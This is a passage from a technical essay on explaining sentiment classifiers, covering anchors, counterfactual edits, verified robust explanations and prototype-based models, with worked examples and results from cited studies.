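Lopardo and Garreau describe this behaviour as surprising and undesirable. LIME avoids it by deleting every occurrence of a word at once, so it gives "very" and "good" the same importance however often either is repeated. If an anchor sampler did the same, it would delete "very" from half of its copies of the review, {good} would have a precision of only 0.5, and "very" would stay in the anchor. The word therefore disappears because of the sampling rule, and its disappearance is not evidence about the classifier.

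### Odd edits and edits that change too much

If a counterfactual search allows almost any change, it may find an edit that exploits a quirk no real review would trigger. For example, replacing "but" with "dull" produces "A good film, moving dull slow", which the scoring rule labels negative because the edit brings the total to 0. This counterfactual is valid and changes only one word, but nobody would write it, and it wrongly suggests that "but" mattered. Anchors can have the same problem. Lopardo and colleagues warn that copies full of "UNK" can be meaningless sentences that fool a classifier.

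Requiring natural text helps with this, but it encourages edits that change what the review means. In an example from Gilo and Markovitch, a review praises the "best punjabi food" in North America, and their search changes "best" to "worst". Almost any sentiment classifier would label these two texts differently, so the change of label confirms that the classifier works but doesn't distinguish it from other competent ones.

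The most natural edits come from people. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 IMDB film reviews while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The workers spent about five minutes on each one, and the researchers rejected around 2% of the results because the sentiment was unchanged or the text was spam. Some workers replaced adjectives or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others made subtler edits, such as changing a claim that the world of Atlantis "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", or putting quotation marks around words of praise to make them sarcastic.

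A long edit of this kind is a poor explanation even when it reverses the classifier's label. One worker changed "thoroughly captivating" to "thoroughly mind numbing", put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and added "who are they kidding?". If a classifier labels the new version negative, the reader can't tell which changes were needed, since "mind numbing" might have been enough. To find out, someone would have to undo the changes one at a time and run the classifier on each version.

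People also disagree about which changes are necessary. Kaushik and colleagues had two workers edit each review. On average, both workers changed 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them changed. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks, and 16.2% for the longest reviews.

A trained classifier may not change its label when a person rewrites a review to mean the opposite. In 2019, a recurrent network trained on the original reviews was right on 79.3% of the original test reviews but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, so it gave both versions the same label in at least 23.6% of the pairs. Kaushik and colleagues attribute this to cues that happen to go with a label in the training data, such as a film's genre, which the workers left unchanged. When they trained the network on both kinds of review, its accuracy rose to 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on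 the rewritten ones. BERT was less affected by the rewriting, even without the extra training data, so whether a fluent edit is "too easy" depends on the classifier.

Human edits may therefore be more useful as tests than as explanations. If an edit doesn't change the classifier's label, the reader knows that the classifier missed something a person would notice, but a changed label tells the reader little about which words the classifier used.

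An edit that reverses a review's meaning can still be informative if a simple classifier would have got it wrong. In another of Gilo and Markovitch's examples, "never dull" becomes "never entertaining" and the label changes from positive to negative. A classifier that added up a score for each word, and scored "entertaining" above "dull", would have rated the edited review as more positive, so the edit suggests that this classifier takes some account of "never".

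Some people defend odd edits as evidence too. The classifier does give them the reported label, and anyone who can submit a review can submit a strange one. MiCE's change from "7/10" to "4/10" produced a review that few people would write, but it helped expose the classifier's reliance on ratings. Even "A good film, moving dull slow" correctly shows that one "dull" can cancel the review's whole positive total. But these edits shouldn't be treated as a sample of the reviews that the classifier will normally receive. Using a language model to fill the gaps makes such strings rarer, but it also makes the behaviour they reveal less likely to be found.

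### Explanations guaranteed over a stated set of changes

Instead of hiding the permitted changes inside a sampler, a method can ask the user to state them and then prove that the explanation holds for all of them. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, do this for neural networks that represent each word as a vector. For every word, the user specifies a region of vectors that may replace the original one. It can be a ball that contains all vectors within a distance ε. Alternatively, it can be the smallest box that contains the vectors of the *k* most similar words. An explanation is a set of words E such that:

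*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ that keeps the words in E and takes the other vectors from their regions

This is a sufficient set for the stated changes. The whole review always qualifies, so the method looks for the set with the lowest total penalty. If every word has the same penalty, that is the set with the fewest words.

Each region contains infinitely many vectors, so testing them one at a time is impossible. La Malfa and colleagues instead use verification programs, which either prove that the label can't change or return a counterexample. One of their two search methods relies on the duality between explanations and counterexamples. For each counterexample, a valid explanation has to contain at least one of the changed words. The search picks a set of words with the lowest total weight that meets this condition for all the counterexamples so far, checks it with the verification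 program and repeats until the program finds no more counterexamples.

To illustrate with the scoring rule, suppose that "good", "moving" and "slow" may each become "dull". The search starts with an empty explanation. The first counterexample changes "good" to "dull", so the explanation must contain "good". The next changes "moving" to "dull", so it must also contain "moving". No counterexample exists for {good, moving}, so the search ends. On real networks, La Malfa and colleagues found that this method often failed to finish. They improved it by looking for counterexamples that change only a few words, which narrow down the choice of explanation faster.

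The permitted changes have to be limited because a guarantee over all possible changes is usually useless. If every other word can become anything, the explanation generally has to be the whole text. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the explanation was the whole text even when changes were limited to a ball of radius 0.1.

Replacing words with similar ones makes a more useful set of changes, but it can lead to unexpected explanations. Suppose in the example review "good" may become "clever" or "fine", "moving" may become "warm" or "touching", and "slow" may become "long" or "dull". No single word is now sufficient, but any two of the three are. One of the smallest sufficient sets is {good, slow}, since the lowest-scoring version that keeps both is "A good film, touching but slow", with a total of 1. "Slow" counts against the positive label,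 but it belongs in the explanation because keeping it rules out "dull". A reader who took every word in a guaranteed explanation as a sign of praise would therefore misunderstand the scoring rule. If words were deleted instead, no word with negative points would appear, as Lopardo and colleagues' theorem on linear classifiers predicts.

La Malfa and colleagues then tested whether ordinary anchors had such a guarantee. They generated the anchors with a language-model sampler and checked them against boxes around the 15 or 25 most similar words.

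| Network | Texts | Average precision of anchors | Anchors with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | SST film-review sentences | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| fully connected | tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| convolutional | SST film-review sentences | 0.995 | 0% |
| convolutional | tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

The two columns of results are consistent because precision is an average over copies, while a single exception breaks a guarantee. Suppose that a sampler changes each word of the example review with probability 1/2, and that one in ten replacements for "slow" is "dull", while the other replacements are worth no points. "Dull" then appears in 5% of the copies. If the anchor is {good} and the replacements for "moving" are worth at most 1 point, the label changes only when "dull" appears and "moving" has also been replaced, which happens in 2.5% of the copies. The anchor therefore has a precision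 of 0.975 and passes the usual test, but it has no guarantee.

The low percentages probably make anchors look more fragile than they are. A box around the vectors of similar words also contains many vectors that don't belong to any word, so a counterexample may not correspond to a review anyone could write. The experiments also used only 40 texts, and simple networks rather than transformers. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that anchors were never meant to provide guarantees. They suggest using their method to add the fewest words needed to make an existing anchor hold for every permitted change.

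A user can also use a guarantee to check whether a label depends on words it shouldn't, such as people's names, by forbidding those words from appearing in the explanation. If no guaranteed explanation exists without them, then changing the forbidden words alone can reverse the label, so they include a decisive set. La Malfa and colleagues found this in a review of the film *Frida*, where every possible explanation contained a proper name. But they had allowed each word to vary within a box around its 375 most similar words, and a smaller box might have given a different result. The finding is evidence of a flaw only if the allowed replacements should make no difference to the label.

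The guarantee covers only changes in the stated set. If "dull" isn't in the region around "slow", an explanation that contains "moving" may still fail on "A film moving but dull". These regions also don't cover reviews with the words in a different order. But the user knows exactly which changes the explanation covers, which is an advantage over an ordinary anchor.

### Precision on real reviews

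To use an anchor on other people's reviews, a reader needs to know how often the classifier gives the stated label to real reviews that contain the anchor's words. The precision figures in the table come from altered copies, as anchor precision normally does. Measuring precision on real reviews would only require finding the matching reviews in a large collection and running the classifier on them, but no one seems to have published such a result for sentiment classifiers.

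The two figures could be quite different. Lopardo and colleagues show a restaurant review that says the food is great, the service is not bad and the prices are fine. The anchor is {great, not, bad, fine}, with a precision of 0.97. A real customer could use the same four words to write "Great location and fine music, but the soup was not hot and the service was bad". A classifier might label that review negative, but the altered copies would not reveal this because "not" stands directly before "bad" in all of them.

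Precision could also be higher on real reviews than on altered copies. People who call a film "moving" usually praise it in other ways too, and a sampler that deletes about half of the other words removes much of that praise. The precision of long anchors would be hard to measure on real reviews, because even a large collection may contain only a few reviews with all of an anchor's words.

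## Whether the explanation shown is the only one

A label can have several equally good explanations, even under a fixed set of permitted changes. For "A good film, moving but slow", the anchors {good} and {moving} tie when a sampler deletes words, and replacing either word with "dull" gives an equally good counterfactual. A reader normally sees only one explanation of each kind and may take it for the reason behind the label.

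Readers can mispredict the classifier if they assume that the counterfactual they were shown is the only edit that would have worked. Someone who has seen only the counterfactual "A dull film, moving but slow" may decide that "good" made the review positive, and so expect "A film, moving but slow" to be negative. It scores 1, which is positive. Running the classifier on the counterfactual wouldn't expose the mistake, because the counterfactual is valid.

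The scoring rule allows many more one-word counterfactuals than these two. "Good" and "moving" can each become "dull" or "slow", any of "a", "film" and "but" can become "dull", and "dull" can be inserted in seven places, which makes fourteen edits of the same size. One of them, "A good, dull film, moving but slow", keeps every word of the original. It suggests that the review was positive because it didn't contain "dull", which is as true as saying it was positive because of "good".

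### Ten runs on the same review

Lopardo and Garreau point out that the shortest anchor may not be unique. One of their test classifiers labels a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or both "very" and "good". If a review contains each of these words once, {not, bad} and {very, good} tie. Repeating "very" breaks the tie, though it doesn't affect the classifier's label. When "very" occurs four times, {good} alone has a precision of 0.953 and is chosen over both pairs, so the explanation doesn't show that "not" and "bad" would also have been enough.

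To measure the overlap between anchors and a classifier's top-ranked words, Lopardo and colleagues ran the released code ten times on each positively labelled review. Each cell below gives the average overlap (the Jaccard index) for all reviews, then for those with a probability below 0.85, then for those below 0.75.

| Classifier | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 0.69, 0.78, 0.82 | 0.35, 0.74, 0.80 | 0.32, 0.45, 0.59 |
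| 3-layer network | 0.68, 0.68, 0.74 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.82 | 0.45, 0.52, 0.68 |
| 10-layer network | 0.76, 0.80, 0.83 | 0.56, 0.78, 0.69 | 0.55, 0.79, 0.81 |
| 20-layer network | 0.73, –, – | 0.60, 0.81, – | 0.63, 0.69, 0.74 |

These figures measure overlap, not error rates. For one-word anchors, each comparison gives either 0 or 1. Suppose a ranking of the words in the example review puts "good" first and "moving" second, although their weights are equal. If the search returns {good} in half of its runs and {moving} in the other half, the average overlap is 0.5, even though every anchor is correct.

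An earlier experiment by Lopardo and Garreau suggests that such all-or-nothing results are common. With linear classifiers, the average overlap was 0.67 on restaurant reviews and 0.29 on Yelp, with standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.43. The largest standard deviations possible for values between 0 and 1 with those averages are 0.47 and 0.45, so most anchors must have matched the ranking either almost completely or hardly at all.

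The table also doesn't compare one run with another. Lopardo and colleagues come closer with the 10-layer network on restaurant reviews, reporting how much the overlap varied over the ten runs on each review. The standard deviation averaged 0.17, and for half of the reviews it was zero. But a standard deviation of zero doesn't guarantee that all ten anchors were identical. If the top-ranked word is "excellent", the anchors {good}, {moving} and {clever} all have an overlap of 0.

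The choice of anchor is less stable for longer reviews. Lopardo and colleagues compared the released code with an exhaustive search that also estimates precision from samples. For a linear classifier, the two methods' anchors had an average overlap of 0.90 on restaurant reviews, which averaged 11 words, but 0.71 on Yelp reviews, which averaged 133. The researchers attribute the drop to the code returning quite different anchors for the same long review.

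### Why confident labels have many anchors

A classifier that is very sure of a label keeps it until a copy has lost many words, so many short rules reach the precision threshold. The review "A good, clever, moving, warm film" has a total of 7 under the scoring rule. Raising the cut-off for a positive label brings the review closer to the decision boundary without changing its words:

| Total must exceed | Words in the shortest anchors | Number of tied anchors | Coverage of each |
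|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.0625 |

At the original cut-off of 0, any one of the four words of praise is an anchor by itself, including "warm", which is worth only one point. At a cut-off of 6, an anchor needs all four. The number of tied anchors doesn't fall steadily as the cut-off rises, because there are more ways to choose two words out of four than one, but near the boundary only one anchor is left.

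That anchor is also the least useful for other reviews, because few contain "good", "clever", "moving" and "warm" together. A nine-word anchor, as long as the rule for the borderline income prediction, would have a coverage of 1/512 if the sampler independently kept each word with probability 1/2. The least arbitrary anchors therefore apply to the fewest other texts.

Lopardo and colleagues found that anchors also grew longer as they subtracted more from the totals of trained linear classifiers, which made the positive label less secure. The released code added words to the anchors in descending order of weight, as their theorem predicts.

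The results for neural networks fit this account only in part. Lopardo and colleagues attribute low overlaps to the networks often being extremely confident, and the dashes in the first table presumably mean that the 20-layer network was rarely unsure. Confidence evidently matters, but it can't be the only cause. On Yelp and IMDB, all three networks had a higher average overlap than the less accurate linear classifier. On Yelp, two of them also had a lower overlap for reviews below 0.75 than for those below 0.85.

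### Sampling error and ignored words

Some of the variation comes from chance in estimating precision. Lopardo and colleagues note that even an exhaustive search can include words the classifier ignores, such as "indie", if it estimates precision from samples. If {good} has a true precision of 0.969 for some review, about 9% of samples of 100 copies would give an estimate below 0.95. The search might then reject {good} and try {good, film}. If the classifier ignores "film", the pair has the same true precision, but the search tests it on new copies and will probably accept it. The released code draws more copies in close cases, which makes this error rarer.

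More copies can't resolve a tie, however. Lopardo and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search will choose the same anchor from estimated precisions as from the true ones if one candidate is clearly the best. At the usual threshold of 0.95, it is enough that:

- the best candidate has a true precision of at least 0.9875
- every other candidate that meets the threshold and is equally short has a true precision of at most 0.9625
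- every estimate is within 0.0125 of the true value

The search also has to use a slightly stricter threshold for the estimates to allow for their error. By their bound, about 36,000 copies per candidate would give a 95% chance of estimates this accurate for an 11-word review. This is a worst-case figure, so fewer copies may be enough in practice. But {good} and {moving} both have a precision of 1, so they fail the second condition however many copies the search draws.

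A developer could also fix the random seed, so the code makes the same random choices every time. The reader would then always see {good}, for example, even though {moving} would be just as good an explanation.

### Anchors that predict opposite labels

Ties are harmless for prediction when the tied anchors agree on the label. Conflicts are more serious, as in "A good cast in a dull film", where {good} and {dull} both apply but predict opposite labels. Arithmetic gives some support to the view of Ribeiro and colleagues that such precise rules will rarely conflict. Every text that contains both anchors is an exception to one of them. If both had a precision of 0.95 on the same collection of texts, and applied equally often, at most 10% of the texts that contain one anchor could also contain the other. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would reduce this maximum to 2%.

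But the search estimates the two precisions on copies of different reviews, and the copies for {good} never contain "dull", so neither limit applies here.

Ribeiro and colleagues also argue that their procedure for choosing a few anchors to represent the whole classifier makes conflicts less likely. At each step, it adds the anchor that applies to the most examples not yet covered. The number of covered examples is a submodular function, meaning that an anchor adds less when other anchors already cover its examples, so the procedure favours anchors with little overlap.

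Anchors that overlap little can still conflict. Suppose 40 of 100 reviews contain "good", 20 contain "dull" and 5 contain both. The procedure picks {good} first. {dull} would then add 15 reviews, so the procedure picks it next unless another anchor adds more. The five reviews with both words then match two anchors with opposite labels, because the procedure counts how many reviews each anchor adds and doesn't check whether overlapping anchors agree.

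Their remaining suggestion, to alert the user and investigate, is more useful. When two anchors predict different labels for a text, at least one is wrong there, and a reader who knows this can run the classifier instead of relying on either rule.

### Whether a smaller counterfactual exists

Accepting only the smallest edit as a counterfactual would rule out longer alternatives, but proving that an edit is the smallest can take trillions of tests. Suppose an editor reverses the label of a 200-word review by replacing three words, choosing the replacements from a vocabulary of 30,000. Proving that no smaller edit would work means testing about 6 million one-word replacements and 18 trillion two-word ones. If a classifier just adds up points for each word, the smallest edit can be calculated directly, but there is no such shortcut for neural networks in general.

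Practical methods therefore search only a small part of the possibilities. McAleese and Keane set HotFlip to consider 30 replacement words at each position and to keep 15 partly edited texts at a time. This search can miss the smallest edit if it needs a word outside those 30 or begins with a change that has little effect by itself. The reader then sees a valid counterfactual that may contain unnecessary changes, and cannot tell which ones are unnecessary.

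Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, found a way to expose some of these failures without knowing the smallest edit. They feed an editor its own output and ask it to change the label back. The original text is already one solution, so the second edit should be no larger than the first. If *e*(*x*) is the editor's version of text *x*, and *d* is the distance between two texts, the inconsistency is:

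max(0, *d*(*e*(*x*), *e*(*e*(*x*))) − *d*(*x*, *e*(*x*)))

Suppose an editor changes one word of the example review to produce "A dull film, moving but slow". Given this text, the editor returns "A good film, clever but slow", which is positive but two words away. The inconsistency is 1. Changing "dull" back to "good" would have been enough, so the second edit was larger than necessary.

In an example from Filandrianos and colleagues, MiCE changes "fantastic" to "awful" in a one-line review. When it edits the new version, it adds a stray space, although it could have restored the original. Such errors accumulate as the editor keeps editing its own output.

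An inconsistency of zero does not prove that an editor is optimal. Suppose an editor deletes "good" and "moving" to produce "A film, but slow", at a distance of 2. It can then make the review positive again by inserting "good", at a distance of 1. The inconsistency is 0, but the first edit was not the smallest, because one replacement would have reversed the label. Filandrianos and colleagues therefore draw a conclusion only from a positive inconsistency, which they treat as proof that the editor is not optimal.

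They ran the test for ten rounds on 500 IMDB reviews and a collection of newsgroup posts, using MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler. TextFooler is an adversarial method that swaps influential words for similar ones. In each round, they kept the closest edit that changed the label or, if no edit did, the closest edit overall. The inconsistency, averaged over the rounds, estimates how many more words an editor changes than it needs to. It differed substantially among the three editors.

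The test assumes that an editor can undo its own changes, so it doesn't suit a method that can only delete words. It also works only if the first edit reversed the label. Otherwise the original text has the same label as the edited one and isn't a solution to the second task. This matters most for Polyjuice, which often fails to change the label, so its inconsistency may partly reflect failed edits.

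A positive result also applies to the second edit rather than the one the reader saw, which in the "clever" example was as small as possible. Repeated editing is therefore better for judging editors over many reviews than for checking an individual explanation.

### Showing several explanations

The most direct remedy for ties is to show more than one explanation. For anchors, a single rule can sometimes combine all the tied explanations. On the shortened copies of the example review, the rule "good or moving" has a precision of 1, just like {good}, but its coverage is 0.75 instead of 0.5. It also describes the label completely, since six of the eight word combinations stay positive and all six contain at least one of the two words. The standard search can't find this rule because it only considers rules that require all their words to be present.

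For counterfactuals, the explanations in a set need to differ in a useful way. Seven edits that insert "dull" in seven places would teach the reader nothing that one doesn't. A better set would be:

- "A dull film, moving but slow"
- "A good film, dull but slow"
- "A good, dull film, moving but slow"

The first two edits show that neither word of praise alone guarantees a positive label when "dull" may appear, and the third shows that "dull" can reverse the label even if both words of praise remain. A method that always returned the closest edits might not choose these three, because all fourteen one-word edits are equally close. It would also have to reward differences between the edits, which for many reviews would mean accepting larger edits.

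There can quickly be too many alternatives to show. If a review has ten words of praise, each worth one point, and a classifier needs at least six points to label it positive, deleting any five of those words reverses the label. That gives 252 equally small counterfactuals. The phrase "any five of these ten words" describes them all, but only because the words are interchangeable. A network's alternatives may not follow any pattern that a sentence could describe.

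Even a short list of explanations takes more effort to use. In the 2018 user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who had seen one anchor predicted a classifier's labels for 43% of the income cases and were always right. After seeing a second anchor, they attempted 62%, but only 87% of those predictions were correct. On the dataset of released prisoners, accuracy fell from 98% to 96%, and the average time per prediction rose from 14 to 19 seconds. This is weak evidence about sets of alternative explanations, because the second anchor explained a different case from the first and only 26 people took part. It does suggest that readers can use additional explanations, but less accurately or more slowly.

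Whoever presents several explanations can still choose which ones to include. A company that wanted the scoring rule to look sensible could show "A good film, dull but slow" and leave out "A good film, moving dull slow", although both change one word and both are negative. With a trained classifier, it could show an edit to a review's praise and omit an equally small edit to its star rating. Every explanation shown would pass a validity check. Showing more explanations makes such a quirk harder to hide only if the company doesn't choose them.

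Publishing a selection rule would limit this freedom, especially if the company also had to report how many equally small alternatives its search found. Letting readers test their own edits would limit it further. A reader who suspected that "good" was not essential could delete it, see that the label was still positive, and conclude that the counterfactual shown was only one of several.

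## Whether similarity inside the model is similarity a reader can see

In the two-prototype version of the scoring rule, "A good film, moving but slow" matches "A clever, warm comedy" perfectly, although the texts share no scored words, because the classifier compares only their totals. A reader who sees the texts side by side can't know this and may assume they match because both are about films.

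The main objection to prototypes is that the reader doesn't know what makes two texts alike in the model's latent space. The comparison made there does produce the label, but the reader can't tell what it depends on. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of image classifiers that use prototypes, raises the same problem for pictures, where a high similarity might come from colour, from shape or from neither. One of Ming and Qu's positive review prototypes is a string of short compliments with exclamation marks, as are the reviews closest to it, so the similarity could depend on the praise, the punctuation or both.

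### What the closest prototype leaves out

Suppose we replaced the negative prototype "A dull comedy" with "A good but slow film", which has a total of 1 and a negative label in the training data. The explanation of the example review would stay the same, but the decision boundary would move.

| Negative prototype | Its total | Closest prototype to the example review | Boundary | Label of "A film, moving but slow" (total 1) |
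|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dull comedy | −3 | A clever, warm comedy (similarity 1) | 0 | positive |
| A good but slow film | 1 | A clever, warm comedy (similarity 1) | 2 | negative |

With the new prototype, the classifier labels even "A good film" negative, because its total of 2 is equally far from both prototypes and ties count as negative. A reader who sees only the closest prototype can't tell these two classifiers apart.

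Reporting D, the distance from the positive prototype to the nearest negative one, would also help. If a review is at distance *r* from the positive prototype, every negative prototype is at least D − *r* away from the review, so the label must be positive when *r* is less than D/2. A similarity of 0.02 corresponds to a distance of 2, which guarantees a positive label when D is 6, as with "A dull comedy", but not when D is 2, as with "A good but slow film".

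Real classifiers have many more prototypes. Soria and colleagues looked for lists of prototypes and similarities that would guarantee an image classifier's label, and found that the ten most similar prototypes were usually not enough to guarantee it. The lists were much longer for images the classifier got wrong. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends the method to image classifiers that measure similarity in other ways, but there seem to be no such results for reviews.

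Highlighting the important words can mislead too. In the example review, "slow" already appears to support the positive label, because leaving it out lowers the similarity to the positive prototype. It is easy to construct worse cases, such as "A good, moving, clever film but dull", which also has a total of 3. Without "good" its total is 1 and its similarity is 0.018, but without "dull" its total is 6 and its similarity is 0.0001. Highlighting would therefore mark "dull" as the most important word for the positive match. This happens because similarity falls as the total moves away from the prototype's in either direction, so a review with more praise than the prototype counts as unlike it.

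Including the negative prototype in the calculation corrects the signs. For a text with total *t*, the logarithm of the ratio between its similarities to the original two prototypes is:

−(*t* − 3)² + (*t* + 3)² = 12*t*

For the example review this is 36. It falls to 12 without "good" or "moving" and rises to 48 without "slow", as it should.

*This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar calculation to choose which words to highlight in film reviews. It removes up to ten words one at a time, each time choosing the word whose loss most reduces the review's similarity to the influential prototypes. It then highlights the smallest group of words that accounts for 75% of the total fall in similarity. Removing the highlighted words lowered the probability of the predicted label by 52.9 percentage points on average, compared with 19.1 points for an older network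 that selects its own words. As a group, the highlighted words clearly matter to the label. But the test doesn't check whether each word supports or opposes the label, so it could miss a case like "dull".

### Mismatches on photographs of birds

The strongest evidence that the two kinds of similarity differ comes from images. *This Looks Like That*, by Chen and colleagues, reported that the image parts closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that the explanations make sense only if two image parts are close inside the network exactly when they look similar to a person. They trained networks of the same design as Chen's to recognise 200 classes of birds, and tested both directions of this condition.

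To find parts that are similar only inside the network, Hoffmann and colleagues changed the colour values of some pixels by at most 8 on a scale of 255, choosing the changes to make a prototype match a different part of the photograph. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head before the change and the stomach afterwards. People couldn't see the change, and the network still classified the species correctly. The researchers then tried this with the five closest prototypes for each of 200 photographs. At least one of the five matched a different part after the change in 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with another.

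Training the networks on deliberately altered photographs reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

In the other experiment, which needed no specially designed changes, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of half the species. Removing the compression from a test photograph, a change people can barely see, sharply reduced the photograph's similarity to its closest prototype, and often other prototypes became the closest. Accuracy was 80–82% on test photographs with the same pattern of compression and 45–50% on the originals. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression to identify species, while the explanations still showed parts of birds. Compressing training photographs of all species at random largely restored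 accuracy on the originals, to 76–78%, and made the matches steadier.

These results are from 2021 and concern image networks, and Hoffmann and colleagues present them as a call for caution rather than a case against prototypes. The pixel experiment has no direct equivalent in text, because nobody can change a word by an invisible amount, but the compression experiment does. If most of the positive training reviews came from a website that prints a rating at the end, a prototype classifier could match reviews by their ratings while its explanations displayed whole paragraphs about the acting. No one seems to have run that experiment on reviews.

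### Odd matches between reviews

Published examples show that text matches can be just as puzzling. In a negative film review, Wei and Zhu's model matched "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" to a prototype about films that are hard to sit through, with a similarity of 0.68. One of the three sentences that represent this prototype is about a viewer who stopped halfway, whereas the reviewer watched the whole film. The reviewer's phrase also isn't clearly a complaint. It still scored higher than "cheap special effects", which matched a prototype about poor special effects at 0.66.

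Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, give another example. Their model, Proto-Trex, adds ten prototypes to a transformer and multiplies each similarity by a learned weight. For "I really like the good food and kind service here", the two prototypes that contributed most were:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
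|---|---|---|---|
| "Oliver Rocks! Great hidden gem in the middle of Mandalay! Great friends great times" | 0.52 | 8.07 | 4.20 |
| "Incredibly delicious!!! Service was great and food was awesome. Will definitely come back!" | 0.84 | 3.04 | 2.55 |

The top prototype mentions neither food nor service. It ranks first because of its weight, although the model computes a higher similarity for the second prototype.

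A prototype may still be faithful, meaning that the classifier relied on it, even if a reader can't see how it resembles the review. When Friedrich and colleagues removed the top prototype for each film review, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 69.7% with one transformer and from 84.6% to 49.9% with another. The classifiers therefore depended heavily on these prototypes.

Similarity inside the model can be hard for a reader to see, partly because a sentiment classifier has to ignore much of what people notice. Fanconi and colleagues let their model learn a weight for each number in a text's vector, because vectors from general language models contain information for many tasks. Suppose a vector had just two numbers, one for subject and one for sentiment. A favourable review of a war film might be (1, 1) and a favourable review of a romance (−1, 1). With equal weights, their cosine similarity (the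 cosine of the angle between the vectors) is 0. If the model learns to give the subject a weight of 0, the similarity rises to 1. Learned weights improved accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons on film reviews and news articles, but the reader never sees them, even though the similarity depends on them.

*Label Forensics* (2025) suggests that general sentence encoders separate sentiments only slightly. For text classifiers on five tasks, it compares the distance between representative sentences of different labels with the distance between sentences of the same label. Sentiment had the lowest ratios, 1.07 and 1.12 with two general encoders, where 1 would mean no separation. The labels were ratings from 1 to 5, and neighbouring ratings overlap, so the separation might be greater if there were only two labels.

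### Whether the displayed text is the prototype

Projecting the prototypes onto real texts lowered accuracy every time in Friedrich and colleagues' experiments (the figures are percentages, averaged over the labels):

| Encoder | Prototypes | Yelp reviews | Film reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | as learned | 94.1 | 83.2 | 83.1 |
| SBERT | projected | 93.6 | 80.1 | 73.2 |
| CLIP | as learned | 93.4 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
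| CLIP | projected | 87.2 | 63.5 | 67.8 |

With CLIP, projection must have changed the labels of at least one film review in ten, even though the researchers retrained the final layer to limit the damage. The share could be higher, because some labels may have changed from wrong to right. For the same reason, many labels may have changed with SBERT on Yelp despite the small loss, and only a review-by-review comparison would show how many.

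Skipping projection avoids this loss but makes the displayed text an approximation. Friedrich and colleagues found projection unusable for prototypes made of individual words, so for those they keep the learned vector and display the nearest training text. In ProtoSurE, which imitates a language model's labels, Wei and colleagues also show the sentence nearest to each vector, and training may then move the vector further. *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection* (2025) uses projection, but to save time it searches only a random tenth of more than 120,000 training comments, so nine times out of ten the search will miss the comment closest to a prototype.

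### Prototypes that repeat one another

Friedrich and colleagues also include a training term that pushes prototypes apart in the latent space. Yet with SBERT on Yelp, all five negative prototypes are complaints about the staff or the service. They may be far enough apart to satisfy the term, but a reader who has seen one learns little from the other four.

Wei and Zhu report that accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points on IMDB and 3.1 on Yelp without their diversity term, but accuracy doesn't measure repetition among the prototypes. Their printed formula minimises the sum of the distances between prototypes, which would pull the prototypes together, so it probably contains a misprint.

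Image researchers have measured repetition more directly. *OPAL* (2026) scores how often a class's prototypes respond to the same place in an image, from 0 (all different places) to 100 (all the same place). Without a component that makes prototypes compete for places, the scores ranged from 72.1 to 93.6 on five sets of images. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) argues that penalties for repetition are too weak because training for accuracy overrides them. A similar score for text could count how often several prototypes match the same phrase.

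### Whether people choose the same match

Ming and Qu tested directly whether people's judgments of similarity match the model's. They showed participants a short Yelp review and three prototypes, the model's closest match and two random ones, and asked which expressed the most similar sentiment. Participants could also answer "none of the above". There were 70 questions, with about 12 usable answers each.

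"None of the above" was the most popular answer on 13.1% of the questions. The model's match was the most popular answer on 61.8% of the rest, or about 54% of all questions. On those remaining questions, individual participants agreed with the most popular answer 66.7% of the time. The researchers had excluded anyone who agreed with the most popular answer less than half the time, which raises the 66.7% figure.

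Participants could beat the 33% expected from guessing among three prototypes by matching sentiment alone. If half of the prototypes are positive, ruling out any random ones with the opposite sentiment and guessing among the rest would agree with the model 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 58% of the time. The 61.8% agreement is therefore little evidence that people saw any similarity beyond sentiment. Offering three prototypes with the same label would be a better test.

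*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes another study design that would suit prototypes. People see four highlighted passages, three of which a model has grouped together, and try to pick the odd one out. If they can't, the three passages share no similarity that they can recognise. Such studies are expensive, and researchers often avoid them. *Engram Memory Network* (2026), which concerns images, acknowledges that human judgements would be ideal but uses automatic scores of visual similarity. For text, an automatic score would usually come from another language model's vectors, so it would raise the same question about what counts as similar.

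### Whether a match survives paraphrase

Under the scoring rule, two reviews with the same meaning may match different prototypes, which a reader would not expect. "A fine film, touching but slow" has a total of −1, so its closest prototype is "A dull comedy" instead of "A clever, warm comedy". An encoder trained on large amounts of text should treat "fine" and "good" more alike, but it is an open question how much more reliable its matches are.

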